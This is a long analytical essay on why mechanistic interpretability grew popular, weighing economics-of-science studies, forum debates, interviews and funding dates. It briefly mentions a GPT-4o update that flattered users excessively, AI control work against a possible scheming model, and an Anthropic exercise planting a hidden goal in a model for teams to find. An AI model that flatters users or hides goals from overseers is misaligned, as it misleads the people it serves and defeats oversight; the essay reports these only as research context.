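Sponsors may leave a field when its results disappoint, so economists who study science look for changes in funding or leadership that are unrelated to how promising a topic is. The best examples come from biomedicine, because most American researchers in that field depend on one funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the National Library of Medicine indexes their papers by subject.

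### Leaders and newcomers

A premature death is one such change. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. For each paper that a scientist had led in their last five years, an algorithm found papers with similar words and subject headings, and Azoulay and colleagues treated each group as a small subfield. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 others whose leading scientists were similar but still alive, to allow for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the gradual decline of an ageing topic.

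After the star's death, the yearly output of the star's former co-authors in the subfield fell by 20.7% (β = −0.232, where the model multiplies output by e^β). Everyone else's output rose by 8.6% (β = 0.082), which made up for the fall within five years. The new papers came mostly from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its main questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. People who had never worked with the star also published about 38% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1%.

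The stars rarely controlled money or journals directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on NIH review panels and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Fewer outsiders entered when the subfield was tightly knit or the star's collaborators held influential positions, though many of these differences were not statistically significant. The outsiders published no more in total than before, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues say gatekeeping may also benefit a young field, because shared assumptions and methods help results accumulate.

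If interpretability works the same way, the departure of a leading figure would change who studies what more than it changed the amount of research. Repeating the study would require a map of interpretability's subfields that includes blog posts, as well as records of co-authorship and mentoring. It would also require departures unrelated to the field's prospects, and there would probably be too few of them. The original study used 452 deaths, and the standard error on the outsiders' coefficient was 0.029. Standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so ten departures would give a standard error of about 0.2, more than twice the effect.

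### The price of changing topic

Sponsors can also try to steer scientists with money. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded to 453 NIH invitations for proposals on particular topics from 2006 to 2009. He compared the topic of each invitation with the earlier work of scientists who might apply, and found that they responded much more often when the two were close.

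Myers also studied what the grants changed. Winners usually have better proposals than losers, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of the money with the quality of the applicant. But NIH reviewers judge applications in groups defined by scientific approach, while the applications compete for money in groups defined by disease. Myers used these groupings to find proposals of equal quality whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), he reported that winners published more than losers and moved closer to the sponsor's aims, but both effects faded after four to five years.

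The working paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), reported that a sponsor had to offer four times the usual funds, or about $1 million more a year, to change a scientist's direction by one standard deviation. Myers described that as a qualitatively small difference. The published abstract gives no figure but still describes the costs of switching as large. One reason may be that scientists do less influential work on unfamiliar topics. Hill and colleagues, in *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), studied millions of papers and patents and found that the impact of new work fell steeply the further researchers moved from their earlier work.

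At such prices, grants alone would be unlikely to turn many established researchers into interpretability researchers. Researchers who moved into the field without a large increase in funds were probably attracted by something else, such as the subject or its prestige. Graduate students have no specialism to give up, so a sponsor who pays for their training and first jobs could steer a young field for much less than Myers's figure. Testing this would require researchers' publications before and after they applied for interpretability grants, and reviewers' scores for the applications that narrowly failed, which grant-makers would have to share.

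### Caution and the canon

Scientists may keep to familiar topics even when no sponsor asks them to. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013 preprint, published in 2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans built a network from about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts, linking any two chemicals that appeared in the same article. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in new papers repeated a known pair, 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These proportions hardly changed, even though the ratio of untried pairs to known ones rose from 22 to 188.

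Papers that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, against 11.00 for papers with a new link and 12.90 for papers with a new chemical. A scientist who cares only about citations would therefore do better to try a new link if its chance of success is more than 76% (8.38/11.00) of the chance for a repeat. Foster and colleagues thought new links were probably riskier than that, which would make caution the rational choice. But they had no data on failed projects, so their conclusion depends on a guess about how often risky work fails. They also found that prize-winners' papers contained more new links and new chemicals than typical papers, and suggested that the hope of exceptional recognition explains why scientists take risks at all.

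Quick experiments change this calculation. Suppose that a repeat succeeds 90% of the time, a new link succeeds 50% of the time, and every project takes a year. The repeat then averages about 7.5 citations a year and the new link 5.5. If a researcher can instead recognise a failing project after a tenth of a year and start another, the repeat averages about 8.3 and the new link 10. The success rates are invented, but the example shows why quick feedback should make interpretability researchers bolder than chemists. If they still mostly apply known tools to known kinds of circuit, career pressure is a plausible reason. Replicating the study for interpretability would require an index of the models, methods and behaviours in each paper, and a record of abandoned projects, which training programmes could easily keep.

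Crowding may also discourage new ideas. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argued that overloaded readers fall back on well-known papers, and that too many new ideas at once prevent any from gaining wide attention. To measure how fast a canon changes, they ranked each subject's 50 most-cited papers and correlated the ranking with the next year's. A correlation of 1 would mean the order stayed the same. The predicted correlation was 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. Between the same two field sizes, the predicted share of papers that disrupted earlier work, meaning that later authors cited them without also citing their predecessors, fell from 49% to 13%.

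Field size probably explains only part of this. In their supplement, Chu and Evans compared each subject with itself over time and controlled for calendar year. A tenfold increase in papers then raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. They could not rule out the reverse explanation, that a field grows because it has found a fruitful canon. This is a version of the epistemic explanation of interpretability's growth.

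Nanda's estimate of a couple of hundred interpretability researchers suggests that the field is small enough for its canon to keep changing. If the canon does not keep changing, crowding within interpretability is unlikely to be the reason, though reviewers at the large machine-learning conferences may be overloaded. A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), suggests that the slowdown may not apply to tools that a small laboratory can check for itself, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and many interpretability tools are of this kind. Chu and Evans have released their figures for each subject and year, so anyone with yearly citation counts for interpretability could compare the field with others. The counts would have to include blog posts and web articles, because interpretability researchers publish some of their most influential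 work there.

### Benchmarks and companies in AI research

A sponsor has already changed how researchers in AI, interpretability's parent field, judged one another's work. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, reconstructed the episode from 45 interviews, archives and 90,000 papers. From the 1960s, the US defence research agency DARPA gave a small elite large grants with few conditions, including $2.2 million to MIT in 1963. The researchers formed rival schools that disagreed about what intelligence was and had no accepted way to settle the question.

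In the mid-1980s, a DARPA manager proposed giving the money to whichever team's program did best on unseen data. In the first contest, on speech recognition in 1987, a statistical model narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules. The result surprised everyone involved, and a year later the statistical model won decisively. Contests of this kind, known as benchmarks, spread through AI research. They let researchers agree that one method was better than another without agreeing on a theory of intelligence. Koch and Peterson compare the steady small gains that followed to Kuhn's normal science.

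This is good evidence that an institution can make a field more cumulative. DARPA had paid for decades of research without producing agreement, and a shared test produced it within a few years. But the test settled arguments because statistical models transcribed speech better, so the result also depended on the subject. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* makes a similar point about later contests, in which researchers broke the statistical rule that test data should stay locked away and the benchmarks worked anyway.

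Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks later narrowed the field. In 2012, a neural network won the ImageNet contest in image recognition by a wide margin. Papers on deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, then multiplied. Research on rival methods stayed level, so its share of the growing field shrank. If a paper has to beat the best existing score, the safest plan is to make a small change to the leading method. But deep learning made better use of large datasets and fast chips than its rivals, so it might have won even if papers had been judged differently. In a later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, Koch and Peterson describe benchmarking and deep learning as reinforcing each other. Nobody can say how much each contributed to the narrowing, because there is no comparison field.

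Interpretability has no benchmark with this kind of authority, so something else must make it look cumulative. DARPA's experience suggests that a sponsor who established a respected test could change the field more than one who doubled its budget. Someone could look for the same pattern in interpretability by counting papers on each method before and after new benchmarks appeared, and comparing the change with that for similar methods without benchmarks.

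Companies have since taken over much of DARPA's influence. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reported that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Over two decades, the share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author rose from 22% to 38%. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. These figures show where the people and equipment are, but not whether companies changed what anyone studied. The figure for models matters most for interpretability, because researchers in the field need a model to study. An equivalent study of interpretability would record where each paper's authors worked, who trained the model and the sparse autoencoders, and who paid for the computing power.

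Convenient tools can also narrow research, even when no sponsor intends it. Hao and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), found that scientists who use AI gain influence, while science as a whole concentrates on fewer topics. Readable networks and ready-made tools might likewise draw alignment researchers towards the questions those tools can answer.

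### String theory

Physicists and philosophers have had a similar argument about string theory, which treats elementary particles as tiny vibrating strings. From the mid-1980s it was the most popular approach to uniting gravity with the other forces, although no experiment had confirmed it. In *The Trouble with Physics* (2006), the physicist Lee Smolin attributed its dominance largely to sociological causes. He argued that string theorists had great influence over appointments, and that young physicists who wanted jobs learned to work on strings. He thought the community showed signs of groupthink, including extreme confidence and a lack of interest in outsiders' ideas. For example, many string theorists believed that a colleague had proved the theory free of infinities at every level of approximation, but Smolin looked into it and concluded that the proof was incomplete. Smolin had worked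 on string theory himself, but he was best known for his work on a rival approach, loop quantum gravity, whose researchers competed for the same jobs.

In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), Richard Dawid, a philosopher who trained as a physicist, argued that string theorists had good reasons for confidence even without experiments. Physicists had searched for decades and found no alternative, which suggests that few exist. The theory also explained things it was not designed to explain. Physicists first developed string theory to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and later realised that the equations contained a particle with the properties expected of a carrier of gravity. Dawid added that earlier theories with similar support had tended to succeed when tested. For example, physicists had believed in the Higgs particle for decades before they detected it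 in 2012.

Smolin's argument weakens the first of these reasons, because failing to find a rival is informative only if people looked for one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no good rival to string theory exists. If physicists have looked hard enough to have an 80% chance of finding any rival, their failure raises that probability to 83%. If the job market has kept most of them from looking, and they had only a 10% chance of finding one, their failure raises the probability that none exists to only 53%. Smolin also said that alternatives existed, since he was working on one.

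Unlike string theorists, interpretability researchers can test their claims by experiment. Detecting strings may require energies about a million billion times higher than those of the largest particle collider, so string theorists have to rely on indirect arguments like Dawid's. An interpretability researcher who claims that an attention head copies the previous token can test this by patching the head. If interpretability stayed dominant while its findings kept failing such tests, its defenders could not blame a lack of experiments, and a sociological explanation would be more convincing than it is for string theory.

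Some of interpretability's larger promises are harder to test. Nobody can yet check whether its methods will reveal deception in systems much more capable than today's. Supporters may argue that no other approach could, but this is a version of Dawid's first argument and has the same weakness. If most of the money and jobs go to interpretability, the lack of a developed alternative is only weak evidence that none is possible.

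### How strong institutional effects usually are

In the best-controlled studies, institutional effects are moderate. The death of a star scientist changed the output of different groups of researchers by roughly 10% to 20%, and a grant changed a scientist's research direction for four or five years. Changes in how a whole field judges its work, or in who owns its equipment, may have much larger effects, as they seem to have had in AI research. But the evidence for those larger effects is less reliable because it comes from histories and trends without a comparison group.

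For interpretability, it is reasonable to start by assuming that one sponsor or mentor modestly influences what established researchers study, and influences newcomers more. Several sponsors favouring the same topic could have a large combined effect, but none of the controlled studies measured that. The studies measured papers, topics and citations, not whether findings were true, so they give some reason to expect that institutions shaped interpretability's growth and choice of topics, but almost no basis for guessing how many of its results are correct.

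## What researchers say about why interpretability is popular

The studies of other sciences measured what scientists did when money or leadership changed, not their reasons for choosing their topics. Interpretability researchers and their critics have for years publicly discussed why people work on interpretability. Their statements are mainly evidence about why the field has grown, because people usually have some idea why they took up a subject but may be less aware of pressures that affect everyone around them, such as which jobs employers advertise.

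Interpretability researchers also have a stake in the answer, so a statement is stronger evidence when the speaker would rather it were false. Suppose the head of an interpretability team would credit good science for the field's popularity 90% of the time if that were the real reason, and 70% of the time if it were not. Hearing this multiplies the odds that good science is the reason by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. If the same person would credit good marketing 30% of the time when it mattered and 5% when it did not, hearing that multiplies the odds that marketing mattered by six. The percentages are invented, but they show why one reluctant admission can be stronger evidence than several endorsements.

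### The argument over the rocket analogy

In the 2024 post that compared interpretability with the space race, plex suggested that commercial incentives channel idealistic people into work that will improve companies' products. Plex advised readers to get away from circles shaped by commercial pressure, decide how the world might avoid disaster, and work backwards from there to choose a topic.

Some commenters thought plex had the space race wrong. One pointed out that less than half of the Apollo budget went to launch vehicles, that a similar amount went to spacecraft of little use in a nuclear war, and that NASA tended to adapt military rockets, not the other way round. Another thought the government mainly wanted to persuade neutral countries that America was winning the Cold War. If so, the analogy illustrates prestige better than it illustrates hidden practical uses. A third participant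 suggested that AI companies might fund safety research for prestige, to attract talent and look responsible to regulators, but called this the more cynical hypothesis and offered no evidence for it.

In the most direct reply, a commenter said that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to AI's capabilities that would not have happened anyway. The commenter thought interpretability was popular because researchers can make progress, define their projects clearly and get quick feedback. Most of the work that might help to align a superhuman system offers none of this, and the commenter called it "utterly soul grinding". This is the epistemic explanation, and it is more credible coming from someone who often argues that the field looks where it is easiest to look rather than where the answers are likely to be. But the same comment supports an institutional explanation.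 The commenter said that before a line of research has produced concrete results, a laboratory's decision to invest in it depends on what appeals to its leaders and on whether a capable person happens to be keen and available.

In August 2025, Potts was more positive about interpretability's practical uses. He said that the discovery of induction heads had led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer, and that researchers in 2013 had used an interpretability method to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. These examples may not amount to the "major" contribution that the commenter denied, but they make a commercial motive more plausible. Both men's positions are convenient for their side. Potts was answering sceptics who think interpretability useless. People worried about AI risk consider faster AI progress harmful, so a researcher among them who sympathises with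 interpretability has a reason to play down its uses. Another participant in the exchange, citing personal experience, thought commercial incentives might explain much of the safety work at AI companies but doubted that they explained interpretability's funding.

One commenter thought commercial interests influenced the field mainly through careers, and was "quite confident" that a fair number of young researchers choose interpretability partly because it prepares them for well-paid machine-learning jobs. On this view, companies would be glad to sponsor junior positions because they know how to evaluate the work and the recruits may later move to commercial projects. A sceptic doubted that Google DeepMind supported Neel Nanda's mentoring in the hope of finding such recruits, but found the idea plausible for junior hiring at Anthropic. Someone else asked whether people who already knew machine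 learning were instead choosing the alignment topic closest to it. Nobody in the exchange gave figures, and records of where trainees end up would be better evidence than these opinions.

A commenter on plex's post had talked to a fair number of people entering the field. They reportedly found interpretability easier to understand than other alignment research, with cleaner projects, and less weird to an academic or a newcomer. Clean projects are a feature of the subject, but how weird the work seems depends on what other people will think. plex replied that the effect the commenter described was a large part of the explanation and might well be the main cause. This concession deserves more weight than the original suggestion because it weakens plex's own argument. In a later note, plex mostly stood by the post's main claim, but described it as the claim that interpretability is not enough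 to save the world and could make AI more capable. Both parts of that claim could be true no matter what attracted researchers to the field.

### Nanda's explanation

Nanda gave a fuller explanation in an interview that Wiblin recorded on 17 and 21 July 2025. A heading in the published summary describes the field as "probably too popular relative to other alignment research". In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Nanda puts it more mildly. He expects interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed", and he advises people with no strong preference between subfields to choose a more neglected one. Separately, he thinks too many interpretability researchers are trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. He still wants more talented people in all branches of AI safety, including interpretability.

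Nanda's first reason is fascination. He called the field "an enormous nerd snipe", slang for a problem so absorbing that clever people drop what they were doing to work on it. He had found it "extremely depressing" to hear that nobody could understand neural networks. Then he read work by Chris Olah, later his boss at Anthropic, showing that some neurons in image models detected curves. Nanda is well placed to report his own motives, but this one does not fit neatly into either family of explanations. The subject attracted him, but a subject can be fascinating without being easy to make progress on.

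Wiblin asked whether other kinds of safety research weren't just as absorbing. He mentioned AI control, the design of safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to defeat them, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems on tasks that people struggle to judge. Nanda answered that most safety researchers are bad at marketing, whereas several interpretability researchers are good at it. He said safety researchers could present control as a battle of wits against a possibly superhuman schemer, but they seldom do.

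This is probably the interview's best evidence for an institutional explanation, because Wiblin was in effect asking Nanda to compare similar fields. If Nanda is right, part of the difference in popularity comes from how researchers describe their subjects. His example was Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot that researchers had altered to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Many people told him how exciting it was, but very few asked whether written instructions to the chatbot could have had the same effect. He thinks they probably could not have had quite the same effect. Much of the publicity for machine-learning research happens on Twitter, where successes fit into the first post of a thread more easily than caveats do, and Nanda assumes that 95% of people never read past that post.

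Besides the low cost of computing power, Nanda mentioned that beginners in interpretability have better tutorials than people entering newer areas such as control, because people in the field, including Nanda, wrote teaching materials. A field with equally approachable problems but no tutorials would presumably attract fewer students.

Nanda runs an interpretability team and recruits for the field, but some of these remarks go against his interests less than that would suggest. He counts himself among the good marketers and helped write the teaching materials, so he was partly explaining the field's popularity by his own achievements. He had also lost faith in the ambitious version of interpretability, and doubts about its popularity suit his newer approach. His advice to individuals is harder to explain by self-interest. He said he sometimes tells people that they would do more good elsewhere,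 and he was pleased that one of his former trainees, Cody Rushing, now works full time on control at the research organisation Redwood Research.

Even if too many safety researchers work on interpretability, the field may not have drawn all of them from other safety topics. Nanda believes that many people in the field would not otherwise be working on safety, and said this might be true of him. A critic seems to agree that the field attracts people. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 forum post, rejects nearly every argument that interpretability will reduce the risks from AI, but the critic's favourite among these arguments is outreach.

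### The critics' explanations

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* began as a reply to Nanda's list of 20 ways in which interpretability might make AI safer. Most of it concerns whether the work will help, but it also includes some remarks about motive. The writer claims that researchers first studied induction heads because they were easy to study, and compares the end of one of Olah's essays to a "hymn to beauty" with little substance beyond the hope of a lucky discovery. If the claim about induction heads is right, the field's best-known exemplar owes its position partly to convenience, as the epistemic explanation would predict. However, the writer gives no historical evidence for the claim, and convenience need not be a bad reason to study something; geneticists, for example, chose fruit flies partly because they breed quickly.

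A commenter defended researchers who go where they can make progress. The commenter argued that people in alignment reason too much backwards from the outcome they want and too little forwards from questions that give useful feedback, and that interpretability is the best hope of a principled understanding of deep learning. But the commenter conceded that junior researchers were probably putting too much weight on interpretability, given how many of their projects were about it. By contrast, plex recommends the backward reasoning that this commenter criticised. The two could agree about why people choose interpretability and still disagree about whether the choice is a bias or good scientific practice, so asking more researchers about their motives would not settle the question.

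In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) attribute interpretability's popularity to taste and influence. AI has long had "neats", who want tidy theories, and "scruffies", who accept whatever works. Hendrycks and Hiscott think interpretability attracts neats because it offers the prospect of a complete mechanistic explanation. They add that support for the field should depend on its track record, not mainly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

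Hendrycks and Hiscott's evidence is a list of methods that they think disappointed, from pictures of what excites a neuron to sparse autoencoders. Even if every item belongs there, the list is weak evidence about motives, because people can have good reasons to try a method that later fails. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite no grants and no interviews with recruits. They also recommend a rival approach, representation engineering, which they describe as their own side's work. It studies patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual neurons and circuits. And they open by exaggerating a March 2025 announcement from Google DeepMind. They say the company was giving mechanistic interpretability a lower priority, but the announcement was about research on sparse autoencoders.

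Their claim about taste still has good support, because Nanda, a leading practitioner, says much the same thing. He told Wiblin that he has a background in mathematics and really likes complex, elegant ideas, as do many others in the field. He said this taste is often misleading and that researchers should try the simplest method first. Because this admission is unflattering to him, the critics' claim is probably at least partly true. Nobody has given similar support to the claim about Anthropic's leaders and grant-makers, and the dates and amounts of spending would be better evidence for that claim.

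Stephen Casper made a more serious accusation against Anthropic in May 2024. Casper, who had written a series of posts on making interpretability useful to engineers, published ten predictions about the company's next paper on sparse autoencoders. Three came true. He then wrote that he was starting to wonder whether Anthropic's approach was better explained as practical safety work or as "safety washing", meaning research that mainly makes a company look responsible.

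Casper scored the paper by adding 1 − p for each prediction that came true and subtracting p for each that did not, where p was the probability he had given it. A paper that met his expectations would score zero on average, and this one scored −0.74. Three predictions came true, and the score equals three minus the sum of his ten probabilities, so he had expected 3.74 successes on average. This small shortfall would be weak evidence of anything about Anthropic's motives.

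Casper's better evidence was how the company presented the work. He complained that it made broad claims based on selected examples, did not cite earlier research on interpretability illusions, and published without peer review, and that the company and its staff ran a publicity campaign. He thought this had consequences, such as a policy paper in which the venture-capital firm a16z claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Commenters replied that a16z was responsible for its own false claim, and that Olah had told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained. Casper agreed that these points were basically fair, but still thought researchers should write defensively.

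A publicity campaign doesn't show why a company pays for safety research, because publicity can both make the company look good and attract recruits who sincerely want to do that research. One commenter defended eye-catching results because they build excitement about the field. Anthropic researchers later ran a practical test of the sort Casper had asked for. They trained a model to have a hidden goal and had several teams compete to find it, some with sparse autoencoders and some without. This counts against the idea that the company only wanted attractive demonstrations, though it doesn't show why managers approved the budget.

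### Quick feedback and quick rewards

Supporters and critics mostly agree that people come to interpretability because they can make progress there. The work may be tractable because researchers quickly find out when they are wrong, as when they patch an attention head and the predicted change does not happen. That would support the epistemic explanation. Or it may feel tractable because people quickly reward it with a published paper, an enthusiastic response online or a job, which would support an institutional explanation. A researcher who gets both quick corrections and quick rewards will find it hard to say which mattered.

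Nanda says short feedback loops motivate him more than they motivate most people, and he recommends that beginners try tiny projects, which they can drop after two weeks if the idea turns out to be bad. He also says that newcomers in his training programme often produce papers for leading conferences within three or four months. But researchers can publish an explanation well before they find out whether it is right. Nanda described a paper he had supervised on how small networks carry out a mathematical operation called group composition. His team started with a hypothesis, found what looked like good evidence for it and published. A second group then found that the explanation missed several important things, and a third group found the same of both earlier explanations. Nanda thinks he believes the third paper but is "not entirely sure".

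In that case the experiments were quick, but the correction took two more papers by other people. Nanda also said that interpretability researchers can very easily fool themselves, and that experienced researchers often disagree about what a result shows. He heads an interpretability team, so he has little to gain from saying this. His comments weaken the claim that the field is popular because researchers can quickly learn from experiments whether they are right. The experiments may quickly produce publishable results without quickly showing whether those results are correct.

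Potts, another supporter of interpretability, called it one of his favourite research areas of all time and hopes to recruit more of his colleagues to it. Yet he admitted in August 2025 that he could not point to a success story for interpretability in AI safety. His example was an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, they used no circuit or other mechanistic analysis. If Potts was right about the record at that time, researchers who chose interpretability for the sake of safety were acting on hope. Potts shares that hope, but he also wrote warmly of the field's "thrill of discovery" and advised it to diversify away from safety.

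Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Nanda's team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now picks problems they consider important for making advanced AI go well, and they measure their progress on test tasks that stand in for those problems. They acknowledge that much of the work they propose is not mechanistic interpretability. They are urging others to join them, so they have an interest in making the new approach sound attractive. But they have kept quick feedback while giving up the attempt to explain everything inside a network, so they evidently believe that quick feedback does not depend on that attempt. If they are right, quick feedback cannot fully explain why interpretability became more popular than other experimental safety work.

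The agreement about traction is also weaker evidence than the number of people who agree would suggest, because they may have influenced one another. Nanda wrote the list that the 2023 post attacked, gave feedback on a draft of that post, and had supervised about 50 junior researchers by July 2025. Many of the others argue with one another on the same forum and have had years to pick up one another's explanations.

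A survey could avoid some of these problems by asking people for their reasons before they join a training programme, and by including people who considered interpretability but chose something else. Instead of asking about motives, it could also ask newcomers to choose between two imaginary projects. One would be an interpretability project with instant experimental results but no publication for three years, and the other would be a control project with slow experiments but a paper within six months. Those who came for the experiments should prefer the first, and those who came for the rewards should prefer the second, whatever they say about tractability.

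## Laboratory spending, grants and venture capital, and when they arrived

The dates and amounts of spending test Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that interpretability owes its support to Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. They also show whether results came before large spending, as the epistemic explanation predicts, or after it. The table lists the main payments alongside the main results and tools. It includes two calls for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving.

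| Date | Money and commitments | Results and tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI employs Chris Olah and his collaborators | The Circuits articles explain small parts of an image-recognition network |
| 2021 | Olah and others found Anthropic and make interpretability central to it; Open Philanthropy invites proposals (October) | Anthropic researchers develop a mathematical description of transformers and find copying mechanisms |
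| 2022 | Open Philanthropy awards $16.6 million across all the topics in its call (April) | The induction-heads paper; the study of superposition in toy models |
| 2023–2024 | Goodfire, an interpretability company, raises $7 million (August 2024) | Researchers apply SAEs to language models; Google DeepMind gives away Gemma Scope, a large set of trained SAEs |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy offers about $40 million across 21 safety topics; Anthropic announces that it is "doubling down"; Goodfire raises $50 million | Anthropic traces circuits in its commercial models and releases code for circuit tracing |
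| 2026 | Goodfire raises $150 million (February), then agrees to work inside OpenAI (November) | Goodfire reports fewer false statements from a language model and possible markers of Alzheimer's disease |

Grants and venture capital arrived after the first exemplars, but laboratory money arrived before most of them. The table understates laboratory spending because it omits the salaries and computing costs that laboratories pay every year.

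### Who paid for the first exemplars

The Circuits articles showed how small groups of neurons in an image-recognition network work together. A neuron that detects cars, for example, responds when other neurons detect wheels underneath. *Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021), part of Open Philanthropy's October 2021 call for proposals, cites the articles as evidence that people can read algorithms off a network's weights, at least on a small scale. By then researchers had accounted for about 30% of the neurons in one image network, InceptionV1. The largest circuit they had reverse-engineered, which detects curves, had about 50,000 parameters. These results came before the call for proposals, as the epistemic explanation predicts.

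A company had nevertheless paid for the examples. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that Olah pursued the research first at Google and then at OpenAI. The articles might not exist if Olah and a few colleagues had not been paid to follow an unusual interest, though paying them was far less than building a field.

Anthropic made a large commitment to interpretability research on language models before its founders knew whether the approach would work on text. They knew it had partly worked on images, and those results attracted the money that paid for the language research. Amodei writes that he and his co-founders made interpretability a central part of the company's direction and turned it from images to language. In 2021 the company's researchers worked out the mathematics and built the software they needed, and they soon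 found mechanisms for copying and for matching sequences, the kind of work that induction heads do.

If results alone attracted money, OpenAI had as much reason as Anthropic to expand the work, because its managers had seen the same results, produced by their own staff. But in 2025 Amodei described OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having "some interpretability efforts" and urged both to spend more. He runs a competitor, so he may have understated what they were doing. Still, an obvious difference between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2021 was that Olah and Amodei had left OpenAI to start Anthropic. This fits the forum commenter's remark that early investment depends on what appeals to a laboratory's leaders and on whether a capable person is available.

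### What Anthropic knew when it doubled down

Superposition held up the work on language models until researchers began using sparse autoencoders. Amodei says that Anthropic discovered the value of this method, which came from signal processing, "in parallel with others". When several groups arrive at a method at about the same time, no single sponsor can have been essential to it. But the groups may all have read the questions in the 2021 call, which asked whether researchers could "unfold" a network into a version without polysemantic neurons, and whether sparser activations would help.

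Outsiders could not apply the method to a leading model because they did not have the weights. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Amodei calls a medium-sized commercial model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, 30 million would be at most about 3% of them.

Amodei's essay is the clearest public statement of why a laboratory decided to spend more. He attributes his optimism mainly to two recent results. Anthropic's researchers had traced circuits, such as one in which a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activates "Texas" and then "Austin". They had also run the exercise in which teams searched a model for a deliberately planted flaw, and some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. Amodei's stated reasons were scientific, and the results he cites came before the announcement.

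But he admits that there is "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value". Anthropic increased its commitment after researchers showed they could find mechanisms, but before anyone had shown that finding them makes deployed models safer. Potts made much the same assessment of the record a few months later. The timing therefore supports the claim that discoveries attracted Anthropic's money, but not the stronger claim that proven usefulness did.

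The essay's dates suggest that Anthropic also funded interpretability because its leaders thought it was urgent. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's own prediction was more cautious. He would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He wanted to move faster than he expected to because he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. A sponsor who reasons this way will pay for important and urgent research even if it is difficult, so Anthropic's spending doesn't only reflect how tractable its leaders thought the problem was.

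Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a unique commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. He gave mortgage lending as an example of a business where the law requires them. This is better evidence of a commercial motive than the remark about network design that plex relied on, because a chief executive is describing his own company's intentions. However, he was urging competitors to invest, and told them they could prevent Anthropic's advantage by spending more themselves, so he had reason to make the commercial prospects sound good.

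### Tools that turn money into tractability

In July 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of hundreds of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Anthropic released code for tracing circuits in openly available models in May 2025. A student can now download in minutes what would have taken a great deal of computing power or months of engineering. If interpretability has been easy to do since mid-2024, that is therefore weaker evidence about the nature of the subject than if it was easy in 2020 or 2021.

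Even the earliest exemplars came with some help of this kind. Several of the Circuits articles included code notebooks that reproduce their results. One reader of the 2021 call replied that he had begun repeating some of the experiments. Finding the notebooks had taken him longer than expected, so he explained where to look. An outsider could check a company's published work at home, as the epistemic explanation predicts, but he used the company's code to do it.

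The most ambitious experiments have become more expensive. In February 2026 Goodfire described collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters, about 20 million times as many as the curve circuit has. Amodei is probably right that outsiders can still study many parts of the subject without huge computing resources. But studying the largest models, which people worried about safety most want to understand, now requires either a large budget or a sponsor willing to share equipment.

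Free tools also influence which method researchers choose. Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy described SAEs as the most widely studied way of finding features and asked researchers to look for others. Google DeepMind had given away hundreds of SAEs without telling anyone to study them, and this made SAEs cheaper to use than any method researchers would have to build from scratch.

### What the foundations paid for

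Olah, by then at Anthropic, wrote the interpretability section of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals, which Bergal and Beckstead ran and where they posted his text. He asked for research that maps a network's parameters to algorithms people can understand, and he preferred a rigorous account of a small part of the network to a looser account of the whole. He expected most suitable work to resemble the Circuits articles, though he was open to other ideas.

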